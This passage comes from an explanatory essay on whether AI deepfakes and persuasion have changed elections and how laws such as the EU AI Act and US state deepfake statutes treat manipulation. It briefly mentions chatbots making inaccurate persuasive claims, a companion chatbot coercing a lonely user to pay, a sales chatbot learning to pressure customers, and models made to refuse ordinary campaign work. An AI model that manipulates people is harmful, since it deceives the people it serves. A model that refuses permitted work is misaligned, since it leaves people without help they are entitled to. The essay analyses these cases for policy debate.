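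Researchers also disagree about why campaigns have mostly avoided deception. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes this avoidance largely to legal and reputational risk, which leads political consultants and other creators to make their use of AI obvious or flattering. Skeptics usually point instead to limited reach and to how little advantage better quality provides. If concern for reputation is the main restraint, it will do little to stop people who post anonymously.

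### How large an effect could go unnoticed?

CETaS says there is no evidence that AI changed a result, but AI may still have changed some votes. Suppose a fake reaches 5 percent of 10 million voters, and 2 percent of those 500,000 people switch from one leading candidate to the other. One candidate loses 10,000 votes and the other gains them, so the margin shifts by 20,000 votes, or 0.2 percentage points.

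No ordinary poll could detect a shift this small. In a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the gap between two evenly matched candidates is about six points. Two polls would each need about 1.9 million respondents for a 0.2-point shift in that gap to reach conventional statistical significance. CETaS's comparison of results with polling could reveal a large upset, but not a shift of this size.

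The result depends heavily on who sees the fake and what they do about it. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Assumption about 10 million voters | Votes affected | Shift in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 5% see the fake and 2% of them switch sides | 10,000 | 0.2 points |
| 5% see it and 2% of them stay at home instead | 10,000 | 0.1 points |
| 5% see it, but nine in ten already back the side it helps; 2% of the rest switch | 1,000 | 0.02 points |
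| 20% see it and 2% of them switch sides | 40,000 | 0.8 points |

The third row shows why CETaS's point about aligned audiences matters. A viral fake can get millions of views but reach almost nobody whose vote it could change. A switching rate of 2 percent may also be too high for a general election between well-known candidates, given Kalla and Broockman's null results. But even an effect too small to measure can decide a very close race.

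The UK had such a race in 2024. Hours before polls opened, an audio clip spread on X of the Labour politician Wes Streeting apparently swearing at someone who disagreed with him about Gaza. The incident never happened, but accounts replying to the post asked whether it was real, according to the BBC's *This wasn't the social media election everyone expected*. Streeting kept his seat by 528 votes against an independent who had campaigned on Gaza. He would have lost if 265 of his voters had switched to her. Nobody knows how many votes the clip changed, and a national study could not have measured this.

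### Slovakia, Romania and Ireland

People often cite Slovakia's September 2023 election as one that a deepfake may have changed. Two days before the vote, an audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party then lost to Robert Fico's Smer. PoliticsHome notes that the clip was fairly easy to identify as fake, but some people believed it anyway.

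The clip could have added to Smer's lead, but the size of that lead makes it unlikely that the clip decided the election. Smer won by five points, with about 3 million votes cast. To produce that lead from a tie, the clip would have had to move about 74,000 people, or 2.5 percent of voters, directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. If it reached a fifth of voters, one listener in eight would have had to switch.

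*‘Really scary territory’* (The Irish Times, 2025), which discusses Romania, reports that some officials and experts think AI has affected election results. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. The court cited opaque use of digital technology and AI, as well as undeclared funding. The annulment changed the election, but the court did not establish how many votes the campaign had moved or how much AI had contributed to it. The main allegation was that coordinated accounts had gained unfair reach, which is closer to the swarm problem than to a convincing fake.

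The Week's *Believe it when AI see it* describes a simpler case from Ireland in October 2025. Shortly before the presidential vote, a fake video appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won with about 63 percent of first preferences, so any supporters who stayed at home did not change the result. Such a lie can keep even a committed supporter from voting if she doesn't check it before polls close, but it is easy to check because every news outlet would report a real withdrawal. The danger would be greater in a local race with little press coverage.

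### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns used AI far more in the US midterms of November 2026 than in the 2024 cycle. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The project thought its total was almost certainly too low because AI is hard to detect. After the vote, the estimate rose to at least $187 million.

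More than 90 percent of that spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), an NPR report, includes interviews with strategists from both parties. Basil Smikle, a Democrat, thought the ads often failed because they were absurd. One put Michigan's Democratic Senate candidate inside a Trojan horse labeled "definitely not communism". Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican, couldn't remember any AI ad from the cycle, though he thought such ads were useful for reinforcing a campaign's themes.

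These are professional opinions, and nobody has yet measured what the ads did. The losses don't show whether the ads helped, since a candidate who lost by four points might have lost by three or five without them. Parties also tend to spend most on races they are at risk of losing. In Texas, Ken Paxton's supporters ran an AI ad showing his opponent John Cornyn dancing with a Democrat, and Paxton won the Republican primary. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfake ads about the Democrat James Talarico, and Paxton lost the general election. This fits research finding that campaigns are more effective in primaries, but two contests can't show that the ads caused either outcome.

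The midterms weaken CETaS's first reason for reassurance more than its second. AI ads, backed by $187 million, are no longer rare, and they don't have to go viral because campaigns pay to show them. But most of the ads that drew attention were recognizable attack ads from a known side rather than covert fakes, and voters have long experience of discounting attack ads. Steinhauser expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell AI ads from conventional ones.

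Covert operations also continued. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes this case and tests by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, in which chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories but mostly failed to recognize AI-made images, even their own. The Iranian method is a problem for skeptics because it gave fabricated stories a trusted source, which most fakes lack. However, the known audience was small, and there is no evidence that the stories influenced American voters.

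### Can the alarm do more harm than the fakes?

Before the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI-enabled disinformation to an "atomic bomb", according to the Munich Security Conference. Simon and Altay argue that such alarm can lower people's trust and their satisfaction with democracy. Alexander Babuta, CETaS's director, says that fear of interference can be as damaging as malicious content.

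In 2024, people accused a UK candidate of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited, and he received online abuse. Stockwell blames constant speculation and hyperbole about AI for helping such theories thrive. But campaigns' own use of AI also gave voters grounds for suspicion. UK Election Analysis' *The threat to democracy that wasn’t* reports that a Reform UK candidate in south London was represented by an AI image, supposedly for lack of a photographer. In the US, some people claimed that President Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake, citing his skin color.

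Experiments suggest that warnings about deepfakes can make people distrust real videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warning did not make them better at identifying manipulated videos, but it made them more likely to think real ones were fake. The experiments measured only immediate reactions to one kind of warning, so a better one might do less damage.

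News outlets can also spread fakes while debunking them. Another deepfake that CETaS tracked showed a Secret Service agent smiling during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Three news providers and a fact-checking organization were among the ten most influential accounts that amplified it, though they correctly called it fake.

After the 2026 midterms, 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election, KPBS reports, citing figures from a University of California San Diego center. Concern was higher among Republicans (66 percent) than Democrats (58 percent), even though the Republican side had paid for nearly all the AI ads. Such widespread concern could make it easier for a losing candidate to reject a legitimate result, even if no deepfake changed a vote.

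This evidence doesn't show that every warning was mistaken. US regulators fined a political consultant $6 million for using a clone of Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary, and OpenAI and Google limited what their chatbots would say about that year's election. Such precautions may partly explain why so little happened in 2024, so skeptics can't treat that outcome entirely as evidence that they were unnecessary.

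## Can manipulation be regulated without restricting lawful speech?

Critics of rules against AI manipulation argue that nobody can define manipulation precisely enough for people to know in advance what the law forbids. They also argue that even a clear rule can suppress speech people have a right to. For example, a ban on every AI-generated image of a politician would be clear, but it would also outlaw political cartoons made with AI.

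### One message, three definitions

Suppose a candidate for mayor has a chatbot write to voters individually. One message goes to a widow who lives alone on a street where there was a burglary last month. It tells her that burglaries rose 18 percent last year and that the mayor cut 40 police jobs, then asks who will come when she calls. Both figures are true, but the message leaves out that burglaries had halved over the previous decade and that the 40 jobs were already vacant.

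Many people would call this manipulative, but it is hard to say why. Three common suggestions are that manipulation is hidden, that it bypasses reasoning, and that it exploits a weakness.

The widow knows the sender wants her vote, but not that AI wrote the message or that the campaign chose it because of the burglary. Yet politicians have long used speechwriters without saying so, and advertisers rarely explain why they picked a particular household. A rule against hidden influence would cover both practices. It would not cover open abuse, such as a companion chatbot telling a lonely user it will stop talking to her unless she pays for an upgrade.

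A message about a rise in burglaries may frighten someone, but the rise is a good reason to care about policing. Charity appeals and political rallies often rely far more on emotion. A rule against bypassing people's reasoning would also not cover the inaccurate claims chatbots made in the persuasion experiments, because the people who accepted them were still reasoning, but from bad information.

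Whether a message exploits people's weaknesses does not reliably separate manipulation from lawful speech. A locksmith who leaflets a street where residents fear burglary is lawfully profiting from that fear, while the fake video of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race could have fooled anyone, vulnerable or not.

Lawmakers could require all three features. That would exempt the speechwriter and the locksmith, but it would also leave most of the abuses above legal. Falsehood is easier to test for, but this message contains no false statements. Its fault, if it has one, is that it includes only the facts that help the candidate, and every campaign chooses facts that way.

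### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, is the most prominent attempt to write a general rule. It bans AI systems that meet three conditions together:

- The system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- The aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
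- The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Act does not define "manipulative". How much intent matters is also unclear, because the technique must be purposeful but the distortion can be unintended. For example, a sales chatbot might learn to pressure customers without anyone designing it to.

The European Commission addressed these questions in guidelines published in February 2025. It describes manipulative techniques as those that undermine people's autonomy, often by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities, and says a system can use them even if no human intended it to. The Commission says lawful persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but is open about its aims and gives people accurate information. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

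This helps in clear cases, because it establishes that an emotional appeal alone does not count as manipulation and that a company can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But "autonomy" is hardly more precise than "manipulation", and the widow's message remains a borderline case because what it says is accurate, even if incomplete.

Her case probably doesn't meet the harm condition. The Act's preamble associates significant harm mainly with people's health and finances, and voting for a different mayor does not directly damage either. The preamble also says that ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative. The ban better fits a chatbot that persuades someone to harm themselves or hand over their savings. It therefore does little to restrict political speech or prevent election manipulation.

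Defenders of such rules point out that consumer law already relies on open-ended standards. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices defines material distortion in almost the same words as the AI Act, and courts have long applied it by asking how a reasonably well-informed and observant consumer would react. This precedent is a good answer to the charge that "material distortion" is too vague to apply, but it helps less with "manipulative". It is also hard to extend to politics, because a court can compare what a customer was told with what he received but can't make the same comparison for a voter.

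American courts have been less tolerant of similar language. In March 2026 a federal appeals court let California enforce much of a child-safety law but found its limits on "dark patterns" too vague, according to CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction against California children's online safety*. The law defined dark patterns as interfaces designed to subvert or impair a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, which is close to the Commission's description of manipulation.

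The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, lists "harmful manipulation" among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. Its description of that risk covers persuasion and personalized targeting as well as deception. The code doesn't ban these techniques, but a cautious company could reduce its measured risk by making its model refuse ordinary campaign work.

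### American deepfake laws in court

US states have mostly regulated realistic fakes of candidates rather than the broader category of "manipulation". Challengers have relied on the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal statute. The First Amendment requires a law that singles out speech by its content to pass "strict scrutiny", meaning that the state must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Section 230 overrides state laws that treat online platforms as the publishers of what their users post.

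| Law | What it restricts | Court decisions | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Knowingly spreading, with malice, deceptive media likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in an election | Violates the First Amendment and is too vague (August 2025) | State may not enforce it against the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms' freedom to host election deepfakes that users report | Section 230 overrides it (August 2025) | State's appeal pending in July 2026 |
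| Minnesota's deepfake law | Spreading realistic deepfakes before an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result | Appeals court refused to block it | Separate challenge by X Corp. pending in September 2026 |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Deceptive AI-generated election media without a disclaimer | Violates the First Amendment (January 2026) | Blocked |
| Montana SB 25 | Deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election | Probably violates the First Amendment (September 2026) | Blocked for the plaintiffs only |

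The California cases began with a video Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024, in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris called herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it as parody, but Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it and signed both California laws that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

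AB 2839 applied from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in regulating them. He cited the robocalls that used a clone of President Biden's voice and evidence that deepfakes can influence voters. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to.

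The law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves with a disclaimer, but other people could not. Almost anyone who received a banned video could sue, including over a repost, which created a risk of malicious lawsuits. Satirists could avoid liability only by adding a label so large that it would often have filled the screen.

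Mendez also found the law too vague. Whether a video harms a candidate's chances depends on who watches it. A fake of a candidate calling for open borders, for example, might please her supporters and alienate everyone else. At the hearing, the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. This vagueness weakens the defenders' reply that a harm threshold makes a rule clear. AB 2839 and the EU ban both cover harm that is "reasonably likely", but a court can assess lost savings or an injury much more easily than damage to "electoral prospects".

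AB 2655 required platforms with more than a million California users to let people report deceptive election content, and then to remove or label it. California argued that the law did not treat platforms as publishers because it gave them no choice about what to remove. The free-speech group FIRE and the think tank TechFreedom reply in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) that deciding what to remove is what publishers do, and that taking away the choice is the most direct way to regulate it.

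Ruling on a claim by the video platform Rumble, Mendez agreed that Section 230 overrides AB 2655 but did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), he also left the satirists' claims undecided because California had agreed not to enforce the law against online services that Section 230 covers. The basis for the ruling matters because Congress could amend Section 230 to permit such laws but can't override the First Amendment by statute.

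FIRE and TechFreedom want the appeals court to rule on free speech too. They argue in part that a state must prove that a real problem exists and that its law would address it, and they cite a review of 78 deepfakes by two of the skeptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, to show that California has not done so. In the AB 2839 case, Mendez had already found the state's interest compelling and still ruled against the state. The free-speech objection can therefore succeed even if the skeptics are wrong about the danger.

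The brief also argues that AB 2655 would suppress true messages. A campaign might make a deepfake of an opponent reading his own posts aloud, and the law could require its removal because he wrote the words but never spoke them. The objection is fair, though such a video can still mislead viewers about his tone or when he expressed the view.

Minnesota's law has fared better so far. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, read an exception for parody into the law, though the text contains none, and on that basis refused to block it, according to *Minnesota Gets Another Big, Beautiful First Amendment Smackdown* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet RedState. The exception protects obvious jokes, but some people mistook the California plaintiffs' parodies for real recordings. The law's constitutionality remains unsettled. X Corp. is also challenging it, and in September 2026 Minnesota's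 attorney general asked a judge to dismiss that case, arguing that the company had not shown a credible threat of prosecution (Rothauser, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, 2026).

### Why political lies have legal protection

In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Its decision in *United States v. Alvarez* means the government can't punish a statement just because it is false. Punishing false statements is most concerning in politics, because officials who decide which campaign claims are true may be judging their own opponents. People who fear punishment may avoid saying things that are true but hard to prove. Rivals and journalists can also answer a false claim publicly.

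The state can punish some lies because they cause more specific harm. In fraud, someone relies on a lie and loses something as a result. Defamation harms the reputation of an identifiable person, and a public figure who sues must also show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Satire is usually neither, since its audience isn't meant to believe that the events happened.

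AB 2839 included some of these limits, such as the requirement of malice. But Mendez found that it did not require anyone to have relied on the fake or suffered an injury, and that it let people who had not been harmed sue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supported the law, compared it with rules against impersonating officials or misusing a person's likeness, but conceded that AB 2839 went further.

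Lies about voting procedure are easier to regulate. Officials can verify an election date or a polling place without judging anyone's politics, and a voter who gets either wrong may lose her vote. Mendez suggested that California could write a narrower law against demonstrably false claims about when, where or how to vote.

Even this category includes disputed cases. A 2023 Minnesota law made it a crime to spread certain false information about voting within 60 days of an election. The conservative group Minnesota Voters Alliance wanted to argue from the state constitution that people still serving felony sentences cannot vote, although a state statute lets them vote once they leave prison. In August 2026 the Eighth Circuit ordered a lower court to block the law as applied to the group. It treated the group's claim as an opinion about what the constitution requires, which a false polling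 date would not be. Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) notes that nobody else is exempt.

### Are labels a better answer?

A disclosure rule seems to answer much of the free-speech objection, because it lets people publish what they like as long as they say how they made it. The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law* quotes the political scientist Danny de Gracia, who argued that labels would not seriously inconvenience the Babylon Bee, a satirical website that challenged the law.

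The judge in Hawaii disagreed, finding that a compulsory disclaimer would change the message of the satire. Mendez had similarly written that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". These rulings undercut an assessment in *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV*, by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. R Street wrote after the 2024 election that bans were probably unconstitutional but that disclosure rules were legally safer, partly because nobody had yet challenged one successfully.

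Exempting satire does not necessarily solve the problem. In Montana, a political group sent mailers showing candidates holding pride flags. A judge found that the state's AI labeling law probably violated the group's rights, partly because of its exemptions for satire and parody, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026). Such exemptions ease the burden on satirists, but they also make the law treat speech differently depending on its content. The attorney general's office replied that "Montanans deserve to know when they're being deceived".

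Disclosure rules have a better chance when they cover fewer speakers. National Law Review's *Don't California My Arizona* (2026) describes another California law, AB 2355, which requires political committees to put a short, fixed notice on ads that AI generated or substantially altered. The law does not apply to ordinary citizens, and it is fairly clear because a committee only has to know how it made the ad. A rule that requires labels only on "deceptive" media does little to answer the vagueness objection, because people still have to guess what counts.

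The same article recommends Arizona's approach, which requires creators of deceptive deepfakes of candidates to disclose the use of AI during the 90 days before an election and exempts satire. Penalties are $10 a day for the first 15 days and $25 a day after that, so a fake left up unlabeled for all 90 days would cost its creator $2,025. That is unlikely to silence satirists, but it won't deter a well-funded campaign either. The exemption could also face the same challenge as Montana's.

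It is unclear whether labels help voters. R Street found no clear evidence that they improve transparency or trust, and warns that they can backfire. It favors applying existing laws on fraud, defamation and misrepresentation to AI instead. It notes that 30 states had no AI-specific election rules in 2024 and argues that the public can protect itself. But R Street also found no case of a state enforcing a disclosure law, so comparing states with and without rules gives little evidence of whether enforced rules would have helped.

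Existing laws largely avoid the free-speech objection because courts have already worked out their limits. Their main weakness is that they work slowly. Winning a defamation case two years after an election doesn't change the result, and a candidate can't easily sue an anonymous account or a foreign government. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too quickly for officials to counter. Mendez preferred the challengers' evidence that crowdsourced corrections and Grok, X's chatbot, can check claims at scale. But relying on chatbots looks premature for AI-made images, which they mostly failed to recognize in the Brennan Center's tests.

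None of these narrower laws would stop the message to the widow, which contains no lie and impersonates nobody. A disclosure rule could require the campaign to tell her that AI wrote the message and why she received it. But she would still have to learn from the mayor's campaign or a local newspaper that burglaries had halved over the previous decade.
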